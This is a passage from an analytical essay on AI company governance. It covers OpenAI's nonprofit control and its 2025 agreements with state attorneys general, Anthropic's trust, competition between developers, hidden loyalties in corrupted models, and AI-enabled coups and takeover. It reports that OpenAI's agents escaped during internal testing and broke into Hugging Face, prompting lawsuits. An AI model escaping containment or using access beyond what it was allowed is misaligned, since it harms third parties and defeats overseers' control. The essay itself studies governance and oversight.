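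Even a short-lived secret can be valuable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of confusing warnings when Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. People at two companies had known for some time about what would worry the market. Nothing suggests that anyone traded on this knowledge, but they could have done so without being ahead of the other company or wanting to rule the world. Preventing such abuse is ordinary work for a board, though the sums at stake are unusually large.

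### One project or several

Many people think the remedy for concentrated power is to have more than one company. Rivals can expose a bad product or offer a better one. Customers can leave, and states can play suppliers off against one another, as the Pentagon did. If one company's leaders tried something outrageous, the others could use comparable AI to help the authorities stop them. On this view, several firms are much safer than any single developer, even one with a good charter.

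Others prefer a single project under public control. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A single project would end the race among American companies, so none would have to skimp on testing to keep up with another. It could apply one set of safety rules and would have only one set of secrets to protect. It would also answer to elected officials, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders are not chosen by voters.

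Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, opposed centralising Western AGI development, mainly because it would concentrate power. They were unsure about the other effects. A government can offer better protection against foreign spies, but it could protect several companies this way. Ending the domestic race might also speed up the race with China. *The Manhattan Trap* also warns that a national race to superintelligence could undermine liberal democracy at home.

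Public control is a weaker safeguard than it sounds against a coup by a country's own leader. A single government project would put the most capable AI under the same person who commands the army, and courts and legislators would have no rival system to consult. Nobody could refuse a use and argue about it in public, as Anthropic can. Private companies are safer in this respect, even if the government just goes to another supplier when one refuses.

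For hidden loyalties the comparison depends on how much of a state's AI a plotter needs. Suppose that one supplier provides all of it and there is a 1% chance that someone has corrupted its models. Now suppose that five suppliers provide a fifth each, with the same 1% chance at each, independently of the others. The chances are then as follows:

| Share of the state's AI that a plot needs | One supplier | Five suppliers |
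|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 1% | 4.9% |
| Two fifths | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three fifths | 1% | 0.001% |

The figures are made up, and the lower two rows overstate the plotters' chances by assuming that people at different companies would work together. Five suppliers are far safer than one if a plot needs most of the system, but about five times as dangerous if a fifth is enough. A fifth might be enough, because a faction can win without most of the guns. Singh (2014) argues in *Seizing Power* that coups succeed when soldiers believe that everyone else will go along. AI systems whose behavior didn't depend on who seemed likely to win would be harder to sway this way. That would make several suppliers safer, provided that the uncorrupted systems were ready to resist.

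Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and that companies share their most powerful systems with more than one outside body. The case for both looks strong because they reduce what a few people could do with exclusive access, and they don't require merging the companies or trusting any one of them.

Competition works best when the person harmed is a customer who can see the harm and switch to a supplier that doesn't do the same thing. It restrains high prices, poor service and arbitrary refusals to sell, and makes it hard for one company to extort concessions from a government. But customers won't leave a supplier over a hidden loyalty they haven't noticed, and people under surveillance don't choose the supplier. When a government wants AI that will obey unlawful orders, competition may even help it find a seller.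 Rivals also don't check one another when they all want the same thing from lawmakers, such as lower taxes on AI profits.

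## Whether a competing firm's governance can change what it does

Competition also restrains boards. AI companies need enormous sums for computing power, and they recruit from the same small pool of researchers. If a board turns down profitable work or delays a release, investors and staff can leave for a rival that doesn't. The board then has to act as its rivals do, or the company will fall so far behind that its good behaviour no longer matters. If that is right, it makes no difference who appoints the directors of an AI company with serious competitors.

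### Whether investors refuse to fund an unusual structure

OpenAI used this argument to explain why it had to change its structure, which it said deterred investors. In a court filing that Not for Private Gain quotes, OpenAI reported that recent investors had insisted on terms that would release them from some funding commitments or let them reclaim their money with interest if the company failed to simplify its capital structure. In May 2026, Altman testified in a lawsuit Musk had brought that moving to a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

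Press reports from autumn 2024 seem to contradict this. They said investors offered more than OpenAI wanted to take in its $6.6 billion funding round. But a commenter on Wiblin and Chan Loui's *Emergency pod* (2025), a podcast episode posted on the EA Forum, pointed out that investors could get their money back if OpenAI did not convert on time. They may therefore have wanted a stake in the company OpenAI had promised to become.

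Later events are better evidence. In 2025 OpenAI scrapped the profit cap but left the nonprofit in control. Its valuation rose from $300 billion that April to $852 billion in May 2026, according to Click2Houston (2026). AI companies in general became much more valuable over that period, so nonprofit control may still have lowered OpenAI's valuation. But the rise suggests that investors objected to the profit cap far more than to nonprofit control. The coalition had suspected this, and complained that OpenAI never explained why a simpler capital structure required removing the nonprofit.

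Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from selling shares. Anthropic had warned buyers in its filing that they generally wouldn't be able to affect the outcome of any shareholder vote. Investors are used to having little voting power. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, which usually leaves the founders with most of the votes.

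Investors will fund a company they can't control, provided they share fully in its profits, but they can refuse to fund it again if its directors make expensive decisions. Anthropic is likely to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

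### Whether OpenAI's mission requires it to keep up

Commenters on the podcast episode disagreed about whether OpenAI's mission would suffer if nonprofit control slowed the company down. One thought OpenAI might tell the court that it would lose the race without huge investment, which it couldn't get while the nonprofit was in charge. If the original plan was bound to fail, a charity could reasonably adopt another, much as a nonprofit that can no longer keep a small rural hospital going might sell it.

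Another commenter asked why losing a race would doom the mission. OpenAI's goal in 2015 was to advance digital intelligence in whatever way would most benefit humanity. Redwood Research, a small AI safety group, could claim the same goal, and nobody thinks it has to beat Google. The first commenter agreed that OpenAI didn't need to be first, but doubted that it could do much to advance digital intelligence without staying competitive. A lot would depend on how much its governance structure slowed it down.

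A company that starts level with its rivals but progresses 10% more slowly falls about 1.2 months further behind each year.

| Slower by | Months behind after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 30% | 3.6 | 10.8 | 18 |

Open-weight models are probably about eight months behind the leaders today, and people still rely on them for serious work, as Hugging Face did after the break-in. If OpenAI progressed 10% more slowly than the leaders, it would take more than six years to fall that far behind. At 30% slower, it would take just over two. These figures ignore what a slower company would learn from faster ones, which would help it. They also assume that the leaders keep a steady pace. If AI began to speed up the leaders' research, a lag of a few months could become impossible to close. The case for sacrificing almost anything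 to keep up is therefore strongest if only one company can win, the premise Altman set aside when he dropped the profit cap.

OpenAI's own documents support both commenters. According to the Charter, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. But neither the Charter nor Brockman's 2019 account of the mission requires OpenAI to reach AGI first.

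Not for Private Gain accepted that competitive strength might help the mission indirectly, but argued that OpenAI could justify a restructuring only by showing that humanity is better off if it builds AGI before its competitors do. The coalition doubted this, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release date and broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team. It added that if the concern is that a Chinese company will build AGI first, OpenAI could give its computing power, staff and technology to another American developer or to the government.

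This is a persuasive reading of the charity's purpose, but acting on it would require the cooperation of thousands of employees whose shares would lose most of their value.

### Whether the promise to stop and assist still stands

The coalition's suggestion is close to the Charter's promise that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values nears AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it instead. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

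OpenAI still had the Charter, with its promise to step aside, on its website in June 2026. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, omits the promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) listed the five April principles as the core principles that guide its work. OpenAI has not explicitly withdrawn the promise, but it would be unwise to count on it.

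Altman's document is vaguer. In it, he expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before OpenAI goes any further. That may suit a field of several companies better, since all of them could pause together. But it is a prediction about what will be necessary and doesn't commit OpenAI to anything in particular.

The original promise was hard to apply to several rivals because it seems written for a race with one front-runner that OpenAI could recognise and join. First place changed hands so often in 2026 that a company that took the promise literally might have had to stop competing, help the leader and start competing again several times. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI and say that safety is their purpose, took the lead in June, and OpenAI responded within weeks with a stronger model of its own. The promise's terms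 are so loose that OpenAI could say for a long time that Anthropic was not yet close enough to AGI.

OpenAI can also rewrite its commitments. Gioino (2026) notes in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the statement when it restructured.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman. No investor had the legal power to block the firing or replace the directors. Within days, employees threatened to resign en masse and move to Microsoft, which had assured them all of jobs. The board took Altman back, and most of the directors who had voted him out left. Most of their successors came from senior positions in government and the technology industry.

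A former director later said the board had fired Altman to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". The board may have had good reasons. DW reported that at the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer cited a former director's testimony that Altman had fostered a "toxic culture of lying". Altman disputed testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. But in 2023 the directors explained very little to the staff, who had a lot to lose. Outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares. Three months after Altman's return, employees could sell at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

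The structure therefore changed who ran OpenAI for a few days, and the lasting change was to the board itself. The episode is the best evidence for the competitive argument, because the staff could credibly threaten to resign when a rival would employ them. With nowhere else to build advanced AI, they would have had much less power over the board. So a nonprofit board may be weakest in the kind of field Altman described in 2025, with many great AGI companies.

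### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, offers an explanation of what happened. It builds on a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why publicly traded companies drop their social commitments.

Suppose a bidder offers a good price for a clean company and plans to make it more profitable by polluting. One shareholder stands to gain $10 from the sale. She would give up $1,000 to prevent the pollution, but there is only a one in a million chance that her decision determines whether the sale goes through. If she feels responsible only to that extent, she counts the pollution as a loss of a tenth of a cent, so she sells. Other shareholders reason in the same way. Directors who expect this have the company pollute before a bidder arrives, so that no bidder can offer more. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral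 drift".

The usual defence is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. The Harvard chapter argues that the greater danger came from employees and suppliers who own equity, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Like shareholders, they gain when profits rise, but they can also cripple the company by quitting or withholding supplies. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

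The chapter considers paying staff partly in shares that depend on safety results, judged by an outside body. But shares typically vest after about three years, while a researcher's mistake might not cause harm for ten. Another idea is to borrow money on terms that turn the debt into shares if the company abandons its mission, which would dilute the shares of everyone who had pushed for the change. Few lenders may want such debt, though, and the amounts needed are huge.

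The theory fits November 2023 well, but it makes drift look more inevitable than it is. Employees can use the same power to demand caution. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google publicly took its side, although their own companies stood to gain the business. Employees who are hard to replace have a lot of influence over an AI company, and their beliefs affect how they use it, as does their financial stake.

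### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has gone furthest in trying to keep investors from controlling its board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. The trust owns a single share, which carries no right to profits but lets it appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The company must also notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the trust can stop company decisions. It would presumably do so through the directors it appoints.

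The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; the security expert Richard Fontaine; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty.

The founders can elect the other three directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on everything shareholders decide except the trust's directors. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds it. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow the public's vote. The share lapses if the number of founders in their company stays below three for 90 days.

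Among several checks on the trust, a board committee can reject its choice for one of its four seats and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. The committee can do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. This gives a formal vote to one of the groups that the Harvard chapter raises concerns about.

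Shareholders may be able to override the trust. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced the arrangement, that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards the supermajority, nobody can reach it without them, and the trust's survival would depend on the people it is supposed to supervise.

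Someone also has to make sure the trustees do their job. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the trust's design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the company and large groups of long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes, shareholders might sue trustees who harm the business, but they have little reason to sue trustees who allow something profitable but dangerous.

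There is no public example of the trust overruling Anthropic's managers, and the trust has not always used its power. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees were now a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026. His seat was still empty in late October, which left the trust's appointees with three of the six filled seats. Under the rules in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. So for at least five months, as the company prepared to go public, the trust's directors could not outvote management and its allies.

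The structure may still have mattered by limiting outside investors' control. When Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms in February, those investors chose only one director, so they could not have replaced the board to win back the Pentagon's business, though nobody knows whether they wanted to. The listing has made suppliers more important as owners, even though they mostly have no votes. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares and Broadcom about $1 billion. Both have also offered Anthropic finance, and Google competes with it. Because both supply its computing technology, Anthropic can ignore them much less easily than it could an ordinary shareholder without a vote.

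### Founders and parent companies

At other leading developers, founders have far more control than any trust or charity. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Elon Musk controls xAI through his rocket company, SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026.

This kind of control has changed decisions, though rarely in favour of caution. In 2022 Meta's shareholders complained about the billions Zuckerberg was spending on virtual reality, but he kept spending. DeepMind's leaders sought a more independent legal structure for years, partly so that a single corporation would not control its most powerful AI, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it. It is hard to identify a decision at xAI that depended on its governance structure, because Musk has been in charge from the start and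 nobody there can overrule him.

Meta's case counts against the view that competition forces every company to behave alike. Zuckerberg spent years funding a virtual reality project that lost money, against the wishes of many investors, and Meta remained one of the richest companies in the world. He could afford it because advertising brought in so much money. A founder who cared that much about safety could presumably spend as freely on it.

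But the public would have to trust the founder. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) notes that Google's 2004 prospectus featured the motto "Don't be evil", which was never legally binding, and that critics accuse the company of abandoning it.

### Bostrom's proposal to spread ownership

Bostrom instead proposes letting far more people become owners. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI under government rules, and people, funds and governments all over the world can buy shares. Rival states could buy them too, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. He expects shareholders to care about more than dividends, because AGI would change the world they live in. Powerful shareholders would also have a reason to protect the company from confiscation, and foreign governments would have less reason to resent it or race against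 it.

He argues that this would be fairer than a national project. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the figure would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. The comparison offers little reassurance, since both figures represent extreme inequality.

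Hart and Zingales' theory suggests that the more widely a company spreads its shares, the less responsible each owner feels for what it does, which would be a problem for the plan. Large funds that vote on behalf of millions of people could help. A pension fund with shares in every leading developer would lose money on all of them if one caused a disaster, so it has a stronger reason than any single company to want them all to slow down, but it needs votes to act on that. Anthropic's listing gave the public a share of the profits but left control with the founders and the trust, so it achieved only half of what Bostrom wants.

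Bostrom also accepts part of the competitive argument. He writes that if one company holds back a harmful product, another may supply it instead. Wider ownership of one company would not change that.

### When a company has room to act differently

A company has the most freedom when it has its own money. Google and Meta can pay for caution out of their profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep raising money from investors, who can decline to buy more shares even if they accept having no votes.

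The kind of decision also matters, because refusing a customer is easier to sustain than working more slowly. A company that refuses a customer loses that customer's business but sometimes gains others. Anthropic says that its dispute with the Pentagon cost it billions, yet nine months later it held its enormous share sale. Desmarais reports that some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude after OpenAI took the military contract. A company that works more slowly falls further behind every year, and customers may never notice the extra care. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She wondered whether competition from permissive Chinese models would lead Anthropic and OpenAI to relax their safeguards.

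Staff can react faster than investors or customers. A board that wants to overrule a popular chief executive needs to explain its reasons to staff beforehand, and it needs enough of them to stay. It also needs a supplier that won't cut the company off.

AI companies have refused a powerful customer and temporarily kept a dangerous model off the market. OpenAI has also delayed its stock market listing. Altman credited the delay partly to the company's structure, though weak investor demand would also have been a reason to wait. No board has yet slowed its company's main research for long while rivals continued theirs. OpenAI's board removed a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep, but reinstated him within days.

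## The rule-of-law argument for enforcing an AI company's commitments

A board that gives way to its staff or investors still has legal duties, and officials outside the company can enforce some of them. OpenAI's directors have more such duties than directors at other developers, because they run a charity and because OpenAI made promises to California and Delaware in October 2025. The rule-of-law argument for enforcing these duties does not depend on AGI.

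### The argument step by step

1. OpenAI accepted legal duties when it became a charity, and more of them when it restructured.
2. It benefited from accepting them. Donors gave it money, and in 2025 two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in return for its promises.
3. If officials excuse a company from its duties because it is powerful, the law no longer protects anyone from powerful companies.
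4. Officials should therefore enforce OpenAI's duties, whether or not it reaches AGI first.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and even a competitor has relied on them. According to *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, Meta complained to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2024 that OpenAI had used its nonprofit status to raise billions and now wanted to "flout the law".

The third step doesn't apply to every failure to enforce the law. Police ignore many speeding drivers, and speed limits still work. An attorney general who drops a small case for lack of staff also does the law little damage. Officials do more damage when they are lenient because the offender is powerful, since people then can't rely on the law against those who could hurt them most. The argument therefore rules out excuses like "OpenAI is too important to the economy", but it still lets officials set priorities.

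The argument also doesn't show that the duties are good ones. A charity can lawfully change its structure, and attorneys general can agree to new terms, so someone could accept all four steps and still think OpenAI was right to drop its profit cap. The same argument would apply to an animal sanctuary whose trustees sold its fields cheaply to a friend. Because it doesn't depend on anything specific to AI, doubts about the AI race don't weaken it, but it also gives no reason to care more about OpenAI than about the sanctuary. Anyone who thinks OpenAI's case is unusually important needs a further claim about consequences.

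### Precedent and practice

One such claim is that if OpenAI's leaders can escape its charitable duties, other founders might start a business as a charity, attract donations and idealistic staff, and turn it to private use once it becomes valuable. This could happen even if OpenAI went bankrupt next year.

The attorneys general set a mixed precedent. They let investors have uncapped returns, but only after a review that lasted more than a year in Delaware, and the nonprofit kept control and a large stake. A founder who wanted to copy OpenAI would have to expect the same. Few would probably try, because few charities own a business valuable enough to justify the effort.

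The other claim is that officials need practice enforcing AI companies' commitments before the companies grow stronger. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser for her review, and an office that has done this once will find it easier the next time. OpenAI's valuation nearly tripled between April 2025 and May 2026, while state legal offices grow slowly if at all, so an office that can't enforce a promise now is unlikely to be able to in 2030.

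But enforcement gives companies practice too. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true and OpenAI gets away with it, the company will have learned how much it can withhold. The claim about practice therefore supports successful enforcement, but a failed attempt could leave officials worse off than if they had never tried.

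### What attorneys general can do about a charity

Shareholders can sue directors who neglect them. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to go to court, so the state acts for them. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

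OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, but it works and holds its assets in California. A California law, the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, gives Attorney General Bonta primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets and making charities follow their founding documents. It also covers out-of-state charities that do business in California.

An attorney general can investigate a charity. They can also ask it to change a planned deal and ask a court to block the deal, as Attorney General Jennings reminded the judge in Musk's lawsuit. A coalition of nonprofits argued in San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* that Bonta could go further and require OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to other nonprofits.

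Attorneys general also influence who else can sue. A private person can ask to become a *relator*, someone who brings a case on the state's behalf. Bonta refused Musk's application, as OpenAI told the court that April in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). If an attorney general decides not to act, there may be nobody else who can, though whether donors can sue in their own right is a separate question.

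Attorneys general usually avoid second-guessing a charity's directors, and Alexander's post suggests that they step in only against clear fraud. They also supervise only the charity, not the business it owns. Before October 2025, the nonprofit managed the business, so almost any business decision could raise a question of charity law. Now the attorneys general can challenge only what the Foundation does, such as choosing directors or overseeing safety.

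California's authority over a Delaware corporation was also in dispute. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) insisted that it complied with its legal obligations and noted that its critics had raised arguments about the reach of his office and which state's law applied. Five months later, it signed an agreement that described Bonta's powers over out-of-state charities and let a San Francisco court settle any dispute about it.

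### What OpenAI agreed to in October 2025

OpenAI and California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) on 27 October. The next day, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection with very similar conditions. Bonta's promise not to object to OpenAI's restructuring depends on OpenAI having told him everything relevant, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent.

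The most unusual condition is that, on safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". Suppose a new model would bring in $2 billion, but testers find that it sometimes helps people break into computers. Directors of another PBC could weigh the revenue against the danger, but OpenAI's directors have to ignore the revenue.

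Directors can still consider the good the model would do. They can also argue that OpenAI must stay competitive to carry out its mission, and that it needs the $2 billion to do so. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a director who made this argument was thinking of humanity or of the share price.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require extra precautions or halt a release, even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings.

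The Foundation keeps its sole right to appoint the PBC's directors for as long as it holds a special class of shares. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or, in most cases, create other shares that can vote on directors. The Foundation could choose to give up its shares of this class. It must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a move out of California. The notice gives him time to go to court, but he has no veto.

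Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan and pointed out several gaps:

| Subject | What OpenAI accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of the mission | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | Other decisions, such as lobbying, are outside the rule |
| Safety committee | It can halt a release | An unpublished document from September 2024 sets out some of its powers |
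| Directors | Only the Foundation appoints them | Two-thirds of shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months |
| Independence | Most PBC directors must be independent | The PBC's board decides who counts as independent |
| Charter | The PBC must publish it and use its principles | The promise to stop and assist is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation |

Shareholders can remove directors, but it is difficult if the Foundation objects. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, shareholders seeking the removal need about 90% of the remaining shares (66.7 ÷ 74). On the October 2025 figures, they couldn't reach that without Microsoft, which held roughly 27% of all shares. A director who annoyed both Microsoft and the other investors could still lose a seat, though the Foundation would choose the replacement.

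Altman left the promise to stop and assist out of his April 2026 principles, but OpenAI can't take down the Charter without breaking its agreement with California. Enforcing the promise itself would be much harder, because its terms are loose and it has no legal force of its own.

The coalition also worries that the warrant for more shares gives the Foundation a financial reason to want fast growth, even though its own committee is supposed to stop unsafe releases.

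### The first year

OpenAI has barely met the agreement's requirement on directors. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page published a year after the deal, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who had doubted that one project could outgrow the rest of the world. Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director. OpenAI had admitted about seven weeks earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

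The two states worded this condition differently. Delaware required at least two directors who don't serve on the PBC's board, which the nonprofit now has. California requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Hiring Christiano satisfies California's condition if "current" means in office at the deadline, but not if it means in office when OpenAI signed. In that case, one of the existing directors should have left the PBC's board. Even the critics accept the first reading in their report card.

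A majority of 11 is six votes, so Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four colleagues who also sit on the PBC's board. The overlap matters less in safety decisions, because the directors' legal duty on both boards is to the mission. It matters more for the power to remove the PBC's directors, because most of the people who hold that power would have to use it on themselves. Not For Private Gain warned that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's control means nothing.

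The agreement obliges OpenAI to have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but doesn't ban deals with companies in which its leaders own shares. About two months after signing it, OpenAI made a $20 billion deal with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned shares, according to the report card. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that had already called on Bonta several times to investigate OpenAI, asked him to investigate this deal too.

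The Hugging Face incident was the first serious test of the safety conditions. The committee is best known for its power to halt a release, but that power would not have prevented the incident, because the agents escaped during internal testing and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype. However, the committee also oversees safety practices in "model development", which on any natural reading includes how OpenAI contains a model during a test.

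The committee's directors are part-time, and Not For Private Gain said in 2025 that they would need full-time staff and outside experts. The report card treats this staffing and expertise as one of California's conditions, but the memorandum does not require it. OpenAI could therefore comply with the agreement while leaving the committee without the people it needs to notice a badly run test.

Attorneys general had little success getting information through the new arrangements. Senior PBC executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and OpenAI must give the office "timely information about its operations". Yet after the incident Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, 2 October), and Delaware followed with its own (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following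 Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta's office would have had less reason to compel answers if it had been learning what it needed at the quarterly meetings.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from the risky ones, and pay civil penalties. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) covered his account of the case a week after he filed it, when no judge had yet tested his allegations.

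Bonta brought the case under two laws that apply to any company. The unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and he alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models. The law of public nuisance covers conduct that endangers the community, such as a factory poisoning a river. Bonta's introduction to the complaint describes broken assurances to the public and a danger to anyone with a computer connected to the internet. It does not mention the 2025 agreement or the duties of a charity.

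This is surprising, because a year earlier he and Jennings had told OpenAI that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

The general laws have practical advantages. To win under charity law, Bonta would probably have to show that the Foundation's directors had been disloyal or careless, and courts tend to trust directors. To show deception, he can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did. The agreement mostly specifies the safety committee's powers, so OpenAI can honour it even if the committee uses them badly. Bonta kept his other options when he signed, since both sides kept all their rights in any other litigation.

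The suit is evidence that a state can sue an AI company without a charity being involved. If Anthropic's or Google's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Bonta could have filed much the same complaint. States that had no part in the 2025 agreements have acted too. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over the dangers of ChatGPT, in what its attorney general called the first such suit by a state (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company concealed serious risks*, 2026). Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026) reported the same month that 42 attorneys general were investigating the company's treatment of users. Fifteen states demanded answers about the hack in August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

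So nonprofit status seems to matter less than its defenders had hoped once a company has hurt someone, but it matters more beforehand. Nuisance and deception laws would do little about directors who sold control of OpenAI for too little or quietly changed its mission, because nobody could show a judge a damaged computer or a false advertisement. Charity law covers those decisions, and the 21 days' notice gives officials a chance to stop them. No attorney general has a similar right to notice before Anthropic's or Google's shareholders change the rules.

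If Bonta wins, the court could also impose stricter safety rules than the agreement does. For example, it could order OpenAI to monitor its tests in a particular way, but the agreement leaves such choices to the Foundation's committee.

### Whether a company with godlike AI would obey the law

The main objection to relying on law is Scott Alexander's doubt that a company could create something like a god and still answer to California's attorney general. Court orders work because the state can fine a company that ignores them, then seize its property, and finally arrest its executives. A company with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent all of this, so OpenAI's legal duties might bind it only until it gained that advantage.

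The law can act before any company wins the race to AGI, while OpenAI still needs a state's permission to do business. Someone who expects a single winner should therefore want strict enforcement now, although enforcement can't guarantee that the winner will share its wealth or keep its other promises afterwards.

Companies with equally strong superintelligences might also keep existing law to resolve their disputes, a possibility that Alexander himself mentions and takes from the economist Robin Hanson. None of them could be sure of winning a fight, and a fight would destroy much of what they wanted to own. They would need some way to settle who owned what, and everybody already knows the present law. A company that disregarded the rules about OpenAI's shares would also weaken the claim to its own shares.

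On this view, OpenAI's legal structure matters most when nobody wins, which is the reverse of the winner-only view. The made-up figures used earlier gave OpenAI a 6% chance of dominating and a 70% chance that no firm would. Suppose the law would still bind OpenAI in 5% of the futures it dominates and in 90% of the futures with no winner:

- OpenAI dominates and the law still binds it: 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.3%
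- nobody dominates and the law still binds OpenAI: 0.70 × 0.90 = 63%

For the futures where the company dominates to carry equal weight, its legal duties would then have to matter 210 times as much in them as in the others. Without Alexander's doubt, the factor was about twelve. Someone who thinks the winner gets the whole future of the universe may accept 210. But their argument would depend on a godlike company being willing to obey a state official, which Alexander thought unlikely.

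Hanson's reply is weaker for charities. Rival companies need property and contract law to deal with one another, but they don't need a public official who makes one of them serve humanity. They could keep property and contract law and let charity law lapse. If AI did most of the work, the public would have little to bargain with.

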